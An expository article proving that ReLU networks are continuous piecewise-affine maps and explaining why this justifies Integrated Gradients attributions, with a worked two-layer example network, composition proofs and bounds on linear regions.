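# ReLU networks as continuous piecewise-affine maps, and what this justifies in path-integrated gradients

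## ReLU networks, gradients and the problem of explaining a change in output

A ReLU network is a neural network whose nonlinearity comes from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in an insurance application, into an output, often a score for one possible answer. People who rely on such a score often want to know which inputs produced it and how much each contributed. Many methods for working this out use the gradient, which collects the derivatives of the output with respect to each input. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant across regions of inputs and jumps at their borders. This raises the mathematical question of whether a method built on such a gradient can account exactly for a change in the output.

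### Layers, units and gradients

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes a layer as an affine map followed by an activation function. The affine map, Ax + b, forms several weighted sums of the layer's inputs and adds a constant, called a bias, to each. The weights (the entries of A) and biases (the entries of b) are learned in training and fixed afterwards. The layer then applies the activation function, here the ReLU, to each sum separately. Each sum together with its ReLU is a unit. For instance, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is a unit with two inputs, weights 1 and 1, and bias −1. When the sum inside the brackets is positive, the unit is on and outputs that sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. The paper calls the ReLU the most widespread activation function in modern deep networks, though many language models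 use similar but smooth functions.

Without ReLUs, a network's output would be an affine function of its inputs, such as 3x1 − 2x2 + 5, and explaining a change in it would need no special theory. If x1 rose by 2 and x2 by 1, x1 would contribute 3·2 = 6 to the change in output and x2 would contribute −2·1 = −2, for a total of 4. The bias would cancel because it is the same before and after.

The gradient extends this bookkeeping to functions that are not affine. It lists the partial derivatives, one for each input, where each is the ordinary derivative with respect to that input while the others stay fixed. For the affine function above, the gradient is (3, −2) at every point. For a ReLU network, deleting the units that are off at a given input leaves an affine formula, and its coefficients are the gradient there. The formula and the gradient stay the same as long as no unit switches on or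 off. At a switching point, two formulas with different slopes can meet, in which case the network has a kink and no gradient at that point.

Researchers have used gradients as explanations for more than a decade. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score. They approximated the score near that image by a linear function with the gradient as its weights, and they took a large derivative to mean that a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. This interpretation is sound for small changes to that image.

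### Explanations compare inputs that lie far apart

Someone who asks why a network gave a photograph a high score for "boat" usually has a larger change in mind. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened had the cause been absent. The paper represents absence with a baseline, a reference input to which the actual input is compared. It suggests a black picture for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. An attribution is then a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that gives the feature's contribution to the output relative to the baseline. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines in use, including the population average, a random training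 example and a blurred copy of the image. According to the survey, most additive methods are meant to divide up the same quantity, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

A black image and a photograph of a boat are far apart, and many units may switch on or off between them. The gradient at the photograph is determined by the combination of on and off units there, so it gives no information about the combinations in between.

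One can treat the network as if it were affine between the baseline and the input. Each input's attribution is then its partial derivative multiplied by its change from the baseline, and the attributions sum to the dot product of the gradient and the displacement. With a baseline of zeros, the displacement is the input itself and the method becomes "gradient times input". *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this method as a first-order estimate of the change in output when the input goes to zero, and warns that gradients can mislead where the local gradient is zero.

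Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of this with a single input and a single unit, small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For x below 1 the unit is on and f(x) = x. From x = 1 upwards the unit is off and f(x) = 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for all of it because it is the only input. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times displacement gives x an attribution of 0. People call this failure saturation. The output stopped rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 does not reflect the earlier rise. Using the gradient at the baseline also fails, because it is 1 and predicts a change of 1·2 = 2, twice the true change.

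With two inputs, saturation also causes problems for methods that remove one input at a time instead of using derivatives. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) draw a network that can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) its output is 1. Setting either x1 or x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing them one at a time makes both appear to have no effect.

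Gradients can also err in the opposite direction. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, ReLU(x − 10). While x is below 10, both the output and gradient times input are 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input has jumped to 10.01. The attributions sum to the output only if one assigns −10 to the bias, which is not an input. Shrikumar and colleagues object that gradients describe the output's behaviour only at the specific input value, not over a range of inputs.

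### A small network for the calculations

One input is too few to show how a change divides among several, and one layer is too few to show one unit switching another. The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two layers of ReLU units:

a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

a2 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)

c = ReLU(a2 − 2a1)

F = a1 + c

The output F takes a1 directly from the first layer. This is shorthand for passing a1 through a second-layer unit ReLU(a1), which would leave it unchanged because a1 is never negative. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (2, 1). The table gives the sum inside each unit's brackets at these two points and at their midpoint. A unit is on when its sum is positive.

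| Point (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 − 1 (for a1) | 2x1 − x2 (for a2) | a2 − 2a1 (for c) | F | Gradient of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none (kink) |
| Halfway (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (1, −2) |
| Input (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | (1, 1) |

At the input (2, 1), both first-layer units are on, with a1 = 2 and a2 = 3. Unit c receives 3 − 2·2 = −1, so it is off and F = a1. Around this input, the network therefore computes x1 + x2 − 1, and its gradient is (1, 1). For small moves, the gradient gives the exact change in F, without the small error that a curved function would add. For example, raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises F from 2 to 2.1.

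The displacement from the baseline (0, 0) to the input is (2, 1), so gradient times displacement predicts a change of 1·2 + 1·1 = 3. The true change is 2. The prediction is too large because it extends the formula x1 + x2 − 1 all the way back to the baseline, where the formula gives −1. The network's actual output there is 0, because a1 has switched off and other units have changed the formula along the way.

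The problem is worse at the halfway point. All three units are on there, so F equals a2 − a1 = x1 − 2x2 + 1, and the gradient is (1, −2). Multiplying this gradient by the same displacement gives a predicted change of 0. The effect of x2 also changes direction. At the input, a small rise in x2 increases the output, while at the halfway point it lowers the output twice as fast. Each gradient is correct near its own point, so an analyst who reports one of them as the explanation of the change from 0 to 2 has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to rely on one neighbourhood over the other.

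### The same difficulty in current research

The same problem arises in research on language models. To study a model's internal mechanisms, researchers often compare two matched prompts, such as two that differ in a single name, and ask which internal component accounts for the difference in output. They can replace a component's values under one prompt with its values under the other and rerun the model, but this requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching needs less computation. It multiplies a gradient by the difference between the two sets of values, which is gradient times displacement applied inside the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested it on five model families with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. They traced the dominant error to nonlinearities downstream of the replaced component, and found that curvature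 at the component itself barely predicted the curvature that mattered (the correlation was 0.04). *F* is a small example of this, because the gradient at its input gives a wrong estimate of the change in output partly because of c, a unit one layer further on.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with second derivatives. Using five sub-steps, they cut the error by up to 82% on one 8-billion-parameter model. Their analysis assumes that the output is twice continuously differentiable along the path, which suits the smooth activation functions of many language models. The correction doesn't help with ReLU networks, where all of the error comes from units that switch. These networks are affine between kinks, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. At (2, 1), the correction therefore adds nothing and the prediction stays at 3.

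*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) analyses HaMI, a detector of false statements by language models that passes a model's activations through a layer of ReLUs to obtain a score. HaMI first multiplies the activations by 1 + p, where p grows with the share of the model's sampled answers that agree in meaning. Fujikawa and Sato derive that the change in the score is exactly proportional to p, assuming that the same units stay on throughout. But in their experiments p can be as large as 1, which doubles the activations, and units can switch on or off during so large a change. In an appendix, they call the changing patterns "a significant challenge" and replace the single sensitivity with its average over all values of p from 0 to its final value.

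*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that when the gradient at one prompt is close to zero, the one-gradient score is small regardless of how much the component matters. It describes the same remedy, which is to accumulate gradients along the straight line between the two inputs.

### The Integrated Gradients formula

That remedy goes back to Sundararajan and colleagues, who arrived at it from a list of axioms for attribution methods and named it Integrated Gradients, or IG. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ for their i-th entries. The attribution of input i is

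IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the i-th partial derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the change in input i. The formula therefore differs from gradient times displacement only in using the average derivative along the line instead of the derivative at the input.

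In the one-input example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the displacement is 2, so IG gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the true change in output. Shrikumar and colleagues agree that integrating gradients fixes both the flat spot and the sudden jump, but warn that the results can still be highly misleading in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues state that, for any number of inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) if F is "differentiable almost everywhere". They take this condition to include continuity and say that ReLU networks satisfy it.

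To trust the formula for a ReLU network, we need to prove that the output along the line is continuous and has finitely many affine pieces, so that integrating its slope gives the exact change in output however many units switch. We also need to prove that the partial derivatives in the formula give that slope, or say what should replace them where a stretch of the line runs along a kink and the gradient does not exist.

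## How piecewise-affine maps combine

A ReLU network applies affine maps and ReLUs one after another. Each of these is piecewise affine, and whether the whole network is too depends on how the pieces of two maps combine when the maps are composed or their outputs are added. Gorokhovik (2011), in *Geometrical and analytical characteristic properties of piecewise affine mappings*, proves most of the necessary facts in a general setting, without reference to neural networks.

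### The definition and its three requirements

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1. It is convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points, and it may extend to infinity. If all its inequalities use ≤ or ≥, it is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. A map f is piecewise affine if finitely many polyhedra Rᵢ cover the input space and f(x) = Aᵢx + bᵢ on each Rᵢ. The ReLU has two pieces, since it equals 0 when z ≤ 0 and z when z ≥ 0.

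These two pieces share the point z = 0, and the definition also allows larger overlaps. Gorokhovik shows that one can always cut the pieces into smaller polyhedra that meet only at their borders, but prefers the loose definition because it shortens the proofs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the same definition for classifiers but calls the pieces "polytopes", a word that many mathematicians reserve for bounded polyhedra.

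A continuous piecewise-affine (CPWA) map is a continuous map that is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces. Without the limit to finitely many pieces, every continuous map would qualify, including x², because each point could be its own piece. A single point a is a polyhedron (x ≤ a and x ≥ a), and every function is constant on a single point. A zigzag that repeats forever also has infinitely many pieces, but only finitely many within any bounded set. Adeeb and Troitsky (2016) study functions of this kind in *Locally piecewise affine functions and their order structure*.

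A step function, equal to 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0, has two polyhedral pieces and fails only the continuity requirement. A function that is 1 on a disc and 0 outside it also uses two constant formulas, but its pieces are not polyhedra, and no finite collection of polyhedra fills a disc exactly.

The disc function also jumps, as does every map that the polyhedral requirement excludes. Adeeb and Troitsky start from a continuous function that agrees at every point with one of finitely many affine formulas, and the polyhedra follow from that. Two different affine formulas agree, if at all, only on a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). Removing all these hyperplanes leaves finitely many convex cells. Inside a cell no two formulas have the same value, so a continuous function cannot switch formulas there. The requirement is still useful because the proofs below manipulate the inequalities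 that describe each piece.

### Agreement on overlaps

Suppose finitely many closed polyhedra cover the space, and each has an affine formula. Together the formulas define a continuous map exactly when any two of them have the same value wherever their polyhedra overlap.

One direction is immediate. If two formulas disagree at a shared point, the map would need two values there, so there is no map at all. For the other direction, suppose that they agree and take any point x. The polyhedra that do not contain x are closed and finite in number, so there is a small ball around x that touches none of them. Every point y in that ball then lies in some Rᵢ that also contains x, and the formula for Rᵢ applies to both points:

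f(y) − f(x) = Aᵢ(y − x)

The right-hand side tends to zero as y approaches x, whichever of the finitely many Aᵢ appears in it, so f is continuous at x. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) contains a version of this proof. Conversely, if a piecewise-affine map is continuous, we can make its pieces closed by replacing each < with ≤, because by continuity each piece's formula also holds on its border.

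This argument fails for infinitely many pieces. For example, the function that equals 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0 is constant on each of the closed pieces x ≤ 0, x ≥ 1, and [1/(n+1), 1/n] for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The formulas agree on every overlap, but the function jumps at 0. The argument fails there because every ball around 0 meets at least one of the intervals to its right.

Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, build the agreement condition into their definition of a piecewise-affine function. Constructing one in Coq, a program that checks proofs, requires a proof that its formulas agree on all overlaps. For the ReLU, the proof shows that the pieces share only z = 0 and that both formulas give 0 there.

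The small network *F* is a less obvious example. Its formulas at the halfway point and at the input are x1 − 2x2 + 1 and x1 + x2 − 1, respectively. They have different gradients but are equal wherever x2 = 2/3. The border between their pieces lies on that line, so the gradient jumps there but the output is continuous.

### Composition, from affine maps to piecewise-affine ones

Fujikawa and Sato prove in four steps that a composition of piecewise-affine maps is piecewise affine, and each step uses the ones before it. Throughout, the outer map acts on the inner map's output.

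**Affine after affine.** If the inner map is Ax + b and the outer map is Cy + d, substitution gives

C(Ax + b) + d = (CA)x + (Cb + d)

This is again a matrix times x plus a constant.

**Affine after piecewise affine.** If the inner map equals Aᵢx + bᵢ on Rᵢ, then applying the outer map y ↦ Cy + d gives (CAᵢ)x + (Cbᵢ + d) on Rᵢ. The pieces stay the same and only the formulas change. A layer does this when it forms weighted sums of earlier ReLU outputs.

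**Piecewise affine after affine.** Here the pieces do move. Let the outer map g equal Cⱼy + dⱼ on polyhedra Sⱼ, and let the inner map be Ax + b. The composition follows the j-th formula at those x for which Ax + b lies in Sⱼ. This set is the preimage of Sⱼ, and one has to show that it is a polyhedron. Each inequality that describes Sⱼ has the form p · y ≤ q, where p is a vector and q a number. Replacing y with Ax + b gives

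(Aᵀp) · x ≤ q − p · b

This is a linear inequality in x, so the preimage is a polyhedron defined by no more inequalities than Sⱼ. The preimages cover the input space because Ax + b always lies in some Sⱼ. In the small network, the outer condition z ≥ 0 for the ReLU of a1 becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so the preimage of a half-line of z values is a half-plane of inputs.

**Piecewise affine after piecewise affine.** Now both maps have pieces. It is tempting to take the preimage of Sⱼ under the whole inner map, but that set can fall apart. The preimage of y ≥ 1 under the absolute value |x|, for example, consists of x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, which do not form one convex set. The remedy is to treat each inner formula separately. Define

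Tᵢⱼ = the points x of Rᵢ for which Aᵢx + bᵢ lies in Sⱼ

By the previous step, the points that the i-th affine formula sends into Sⱼ form a polyhedron. Its intersection with Rᵢ is another polyhedron, Tᵢⱼ, defined by the two lists of inequalities together. On Tᵢⱼ the composition equals Cⱼ(Aᵢx + bᵢ) + dⱼ, which is affine. The sets Tᵢⱼ cover the whole domain, since every x lies in some Rᵢ and its image lies in some Sⱼ.

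If the inner map has M pieces and the outer map has N, there are M × N sets Tᵢⱼ. Some may be empty, but Aleksandrov and Völlinger's construction keeps them in its list. In the small network, a2 − 2a1 equals 2 − 3x2 on the piece where a1 and a2 are both on, so the ReLU in c splits that piece along x2 = 2/3, the border found above.

The composition of two continuous maps is continuous, whether or not the maps are piecewise affine. Let f be continuous at x and g continuous at f(x). Because g is continuous, g(f(x′)) stays within a chosen distance of g(f(x)) whenever f(x′) is close enough to f(x). Because f is continuous, f(x′) is that close whenever x′ is close enough to x. So the composition of two CPWA maps is also CPWA.

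### A composition with numbers

Let the inner map be |x|, which has the formula −x on x ≤ 0 and x on x ≥ 0. Let the outer map be min(y, 1), with the formula y on y ≤ 1 and the constant 1 on y ≥ 1. Each has one breakpoint, at x = 0 and y = 1 respectively. Their composition is min(|x|, 1), a function that Adeeb and Troitsky use as an example, and it has these four pieces:

| Piece | Conditions | Interval | Formula |
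|---|---|---|---|
| T₁₁ | x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x |
| T₁₂ | x ≤ 0 and −x ≥ 1 | x ≤ −1 | 1 |
| T₂₁ | x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x |
| T₂₂ | x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1 | x ≥ 1 | 1 |

The composition has breakpoints at −1, 0 and 1. The one at 0 comes from the inner map, and the other two come from the outer map's single breakpoint, because |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1. The slopes from left to right are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and neighbouring formulas agree at the breakpoints, where the values are 1, 0 and 1.

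Such a pair can produce at most three breakpoints. In one variable, an inner map with M pieces has at most M − 1 breakpoints, and each piece can meet each of the outer map's N − 1 breakpoints at no more than one isolated point. The composition therefore has at most (M − 1) + M(N − 1) = MN − 1 breakpoints.

A breakpoint inside a network can also disappear from its output. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* has a family of examples that includes ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − 2). The inner ReLU has a breakpoint at x = −1, where its output starts to rise from 0. But the outer ReLU stays at 0 until the inner output reaches 2, at x = 1, so the composition is ReLU(x − 1). Of its four candidate pieces, one is empty and two have the same formula, 0.

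For the same reason, M × N is only an upper limit, and the graph may have fewer pieces. The number of pieces in the graph also depends on how they are defined. For min(|x|, 1), Adeeb and Troitsky count regions by formula, so x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 together make one disconnected region and the function has three regions instead of four. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) gives a function of two inputs that needs five pieces under the paper's definition but only four if the pieces may be any closed connected sets. None of this affects the proofs, which require only that the number of pieces be finite.

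### Sums, stacking, maxima and minima

A layer has many units that read the same input, and later layers add their outputs. Let f have pieces Rᵢ and let g, with the same input, have pieces Sⱼ. The intersections of Rᵢ with Sⱼ are polyhedra that cover the space, and on each of them both maps are affine. Mathematicians call this collection the common refinement. On each intersection the sum is

f(x) + g(x) = (Aᵢ + Cⱼ)x + (bᵢ + dⱼ)

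The stacked map, which outputs f(x) and g(x) side by side, is also affine there. Multiplying a map by a fixed number rescales its formulas, so differences and weighted sums are piecewise affine too. Sums and stacks of continuous maps are continuous. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) uses the same overlay of pieces to prove the result for sums.

In the small network, a1 changes formula along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and a2 along x2 = 2x1. The lines cross at (1/3, 2/3), so the common refinement has four pieces with nonempty interior, and the pair (a1, a2) is affine on each. The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of units. A stack of m ReLUs, each applied to its own input, needs 2ᵐ pieces, one for every combination of signs. Hein and colleagues use a single set of pieces, again a common refinement, for all of a classifier's class scores.

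For maxima and minima, no new geometry is needed, because

max(f, g) = (f + g + |f − g|)/2

min(f, g) = (f + g − |f − g|)/2

The expression for the maximum reduces to f where f is larger, since |f − g| = f − g there, and to g where g is larger. The difference f − g is CPWA by the result on sums, and its absolute value is CPWA by the result on composition, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Adding |f − g| to f + g and dividing by 2 gives the maximum, which is therefore also CPWA. The same holds for three or more functions, because we can take the maximum of two, then the maximum of that result and the next function, and so on.

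Fujikawa and Sato need this for HaMI, the detector of false statements, which averages the k highest token scores in a response. This average is continuous even though the tokens in the top k can change as the activations grow, because the sum of the k highest scores is the maximum of the sums over all possible choices of k scores. For example, with four scores and k = 2, it is the maximum of six sums. The sum of the k highest scores is therefore CPWA, and so is the average.

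Maxima and minima also reach further than one might expect. Gorokhovik proves that every CPWA function with a single output is a minimum of finitely many functions, each of which is a maximum of finitely many affine ones. The function in the table, for instance, is min(max(x, −x), 1). Another of Gorokhovik's results writes every such function as a difference of two maxima of affine functions. Here that gives

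min(|x|, 1) = max(x, −x) − max(x − 1, −x − 1, 0)

### Products leave the class

The product of two CPWA functions is usually not CPWA. For example, x and ReLU(x) are both CPWA, but their product is 0 for x ≤ 0 and x² for x ≥ 0. This product is continuous, but no finite set of affine functions can match it everywhere on x > 0. A straight line meets the curve x² in at most two points, so M affine functions can match the product at no more than 2M of the infinitely many points with x > 0.

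The composition proof does not apply to the product x · ReLU(x). The map from x to the pair (x, ReLU(x)) is piecewise affine, but the map from (y1, y2) to y1 · y2 is not. For x > 0, the product has slope 2x, which is not constant between breakpoints. Gated layers and attention, both common in language models, multiply computed values in this way, so the proofs above do not extend to them.

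## Why a whole ReLU network is continuous and piecewise affine

A plain ReLU network only multiplies values by fixed weights, adds fixed biases and applies ReLUs. It never multiplies one computed value by another, so the results on composition and stacking cover every step. The proof goes layer by layer. If one layer's outputs are CPWA functions of the input x, then so are the next layer's weighted sums and its stacked ReLU outputs. The first layer starts from x itself, which is an affine function of x, and the output layer is affine. The whole network is therefore CPWA, and it has finitely many pieces because it has finitely many units.

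This proves that the formulas exist, but it does not identify which one applies at a particular input. That depends on which units are on for that input.

### The formula for one activation pattern

The activation pattern of an input is the list of units that are on and units that are off. Fujikawa and Sato write the pattern as a set of masks, one per layer. A mask D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. If u is the vector of a layer's sums, then ReLU(u) = Du, because the mask keeps the positive sums and turns the others into zeros. A network with one hidden layer becomes

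F(x) = A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂D₁A₁)x + (A₂D₁b₁ + b₂)

Repeating the substitution for L layers gives

F(x) = (A_L D_(L−1) A_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 A_1)x + c(D)

c(D) = b_L + Σ M_ℓ b_ℓ

The sum runs over the hidden layers ℓ = 1, …, L − 1. The matrix M_ℓ = A_L D_(L−1) ⋯ A_(ℓ+1) D_ℓ is the product of all the masks and weight matrices between the sums of layer ℓ and the output.

The masks depend on x, so the network as a whole is not affine. But all inputs with the same pattern have the same masks, so for those inputs the right-hand side is a fixed matrix times x plus a constant.

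The constant c(D) (unrelated to unit c of the small network) varies with the pattern even though the biases are fixed. Each bias reaches the output only through units that are on, and is multiplied by the later weights along those routes. A unit that is off blocks its own bias and any contribution from earlier biases that would pass through it.

The small network gives a numerical example. Its first layer has A₁ with rows (1, 1) and (2, −1), and b₁ = (−1, 0). Its second layer contains the unit that passes a1 through unchanged and c, so A₂ has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The output layer adds these two units, so A₃ = (1, 1). All other biases are zero. At the halfway point (1, 0.5), every unit is on, so the masks change nothing. The product A₃A₂ is (−1, 1), so a1 has a net weight of −1 in the output (+1 directly and −2 through c). Multiplying A₃A₂ by A₁ gives the gradient (1, −2), and multiplying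 it by b₁ gives the constant (−1)·(−1) = 1. At the input (2, 1), the mask removes c, so the net weights become (1, 0) and the gradient becomes (1, 1). The constant becomes −1 because the same bias is now multiplied by 1 instead of −1.

### Activation regions

An activation region, the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, is always convex. The first layer's sums are affine in x, so "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" are linear inequalities in x. Once we fix the first layer's pattern, the second layer's sums are also affine in x, and their signs give further linear inequalities. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. Hein and colleagues write the region as the intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the same fact to check networks meant to prove that a control system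 stays out of unsafe states.

Convexity also means that an activation region is connected and that a straight line never returns to it after leaving. If the activation signature records every unit of a ReLU network, inputs with the same signature form only one component, although *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) allows for several components.

Three units could in principle have 2³ = 8 patterns. In the small network only five occur:

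| Units on | Where | F |
|---|---|---|
| none | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and 2x1 ≤ x2 | 0 |
| a2, c | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and 2x1 > x2 | 2x1 − x2 |
| a1, a2, c | x1 + x2 > 1, 2x1 > x2 and x2 < 2/3 | x1 − 2x2 + 1 |
| a1, a2 | x1 + x2 > 1, 2x1 > x2 and x2 ≥ 2/3 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| a1 | x1 + x2 > 1 and 2x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 |

The other three patterns are impossible. Unit c receives a2 − 2a1, so it must be off whenever a2 is off, and on whenever a2 is on and a1 is off.

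A first-layer unit switches along a straight line that crosses the whole plane. A second-layer unit's boundary can bend, because its sum has a different affine formula on each side of a first-layer boundary. While a1 is off, c receives only a2, so its boundary follows a2's along x2 = 2x1 up to (1/3, 2/3), where it meets a1's boundary. Beyond that point a1 is on and c receives 2 − 3x2, so its boundary continues horizontally to the right along x2 = 2/3. The activation regions stay convex because a1's boundary also passes through the bend and divides the plane there.

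The CPWA proof already guarantees that neighbouring formulas agree, but the masks also show why. Take the line x1 + x2 = 1, below which only a2 and c are on and above which a1 is on too. The formulas on the two sides differ by

(2x1 − x2) − (x1 − 2x2 + 1) = x1 + x2 − 1

This difference is zero on the line. At (0.6, 0.4), for example, both formulas give 0.8. The difference also equals the sum inside a1. Switching a unit on adds a multiple of its sum to the network's formula, and that sum is zero at the moment of switching. The output therefore doesn't jump, although its gradient can.

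### Linear regions

The last two rows of the table have the same formula. They describe adjacent regions, separated by the part of the line x2 = 2x1 where a1 is on and c is off. The output formula doesn't change when a2 switches there, because a2 affects the output only through c. Together the two regions form one linear region, a largest connected set on which the network has a single affine formula. The small network therefore has five activation regions but four linear regions, and crossing between activation regions does not always mean crossing a kink.

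Linear regions need not be convex. The network ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)) equals the smaller of x1 and x2 when both are positive, and 0 in the other three quadrants, which form an L-shaped region. The segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) starts and ends in this region but passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5.

Much of the literature uses one name for both kinds of region. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) describes a partition into convex polytopes, each with a distinct affine map. If the polytopes are activation regions, the small network is a counterexample. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022) distinguishes the smallest number q of closed convex pieces that a function needs from the number k of distinct affine formulas, and cites the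 relation k ≤ q ≤ k!. The function min(|x|, 1) has three formulas and four convex pieces, so the relation becomes 3 ≤ 4 ≤ 6.

### Other layers that keep the property

Hein and colleagues list the standard components of image classifiers that the result covers. A convolution computes weighted sums over small patches of an image, with the same weights for every patch, so it is an affine map whose matrix has many zero and repeated entries. A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of later layers, and sums of CPWA maps are CPWA. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is linear.

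A leaky ReLU returns z when z is positive and αz otherwise, where α is a small constant such as 0.01. Both formulas give 0 at z = 0. The masks differ only in having α in place of 0, so a unit that is "off" still passes on a small share of its sum and its bias.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in a group. It is CPWA because the maximum function is, but its activation pattern has to record which value is largest instead of whether a unit is on or off. Once we fix the pattern in the earlier layers, the condition that one value is at least as large as another is again a linear inequality, so the regions stay convex.

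Batch normalisation is a case where the answer depends on when one asks. The layer subtracts a mean μ from each value z, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

At inference, μ and σ are stored constants, so the expression is affine in z and can be folded into the weights and bias of the preceding layer. HaMI has such a normalization layer just before its ReLUs, and Fujikawa and Sato rely on the constants staying fixed. During training, μ and σ are computed from the current batch and change with the input. In a batch of two, the larger value becomes +1 and the smaller −1 before scaling, however far apart they are, so the output jumps when the values switch order. Practical versions add a small constant to the variance, which replaces the jump with a steep curve. The training-time map is not CPWA with or without this constant.

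A classifier's scores are piecewise affine in the input, but its probabilities are not, because they are computed from the scores by softmax, a smooth nonlinear function.

### Every CPWA function is a ReLU network

The converse is true as well. Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that some ReLU network computes any given CPWA function from n inputs to one output exactly, with no approximation error. Chen and colleagues explain the main step, which uses an earlier theorem that every such function is a sum of maxima, some with a minus sign, each taken over at most n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute a maximum in rounds, as in a knockout tournament, because

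max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Each round halves the number of candidates, so ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. For one input, this gives a single hidden layer. The function min(|x|, 1), for instance, equals

1 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Each ReLU switches on at one breakpoint, and its coefficient is the change in slope there.

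The theorem bounds the depth but not the number of units. Earlier estimates of that number grew exponentially, or faster, with the number of pieces. Chen and colleagues reduce the bound to one that is quadratic in q and independent of the number of inputs, and give an algorithm that constructs the network in polynomial time. Their bound can be far above what a function needs. For the small network, where q = 4, the bound is 57 hidden units, but the network uses only four, including the one that passes a1 through.

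Together, the theorem and its converse show that ReLU networks compute exactly the CPWA functions. If we know only that a function comes from a ReLU network of unspecified size, we can therefore conclude only that it is CPWA. To conclude anything more, we need information about the network's size or weights.

### How many regions there can be

With N hidden units there are at most 2ᴺ patterns, and usually far fewer can occur. In a single hidden layer, each unit divides the input space along one hyperplane. The largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can create in n dimensions is

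C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ⋯ + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Two units with two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the number of pieces in the first layer of the small network. Ten units with two inputs give at most 56 regions, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns.

Adding layers can increase the number of pieces much faster than adding units to a single layer. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice produces two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, have 1,024 affine pieces between 0 and 1, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 units has at most 21 pieces on the whole real line.

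Chen and colleagues trace the general results to Pascanu and colleagues, who proved in 2014 that the maximum number of regions grows at least exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Montúfar and colleagues raised this lower bound the same year and gave the first upper bound, and later papers tightened both. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) summarises the scaling as exponential in depth and polynomial in width.

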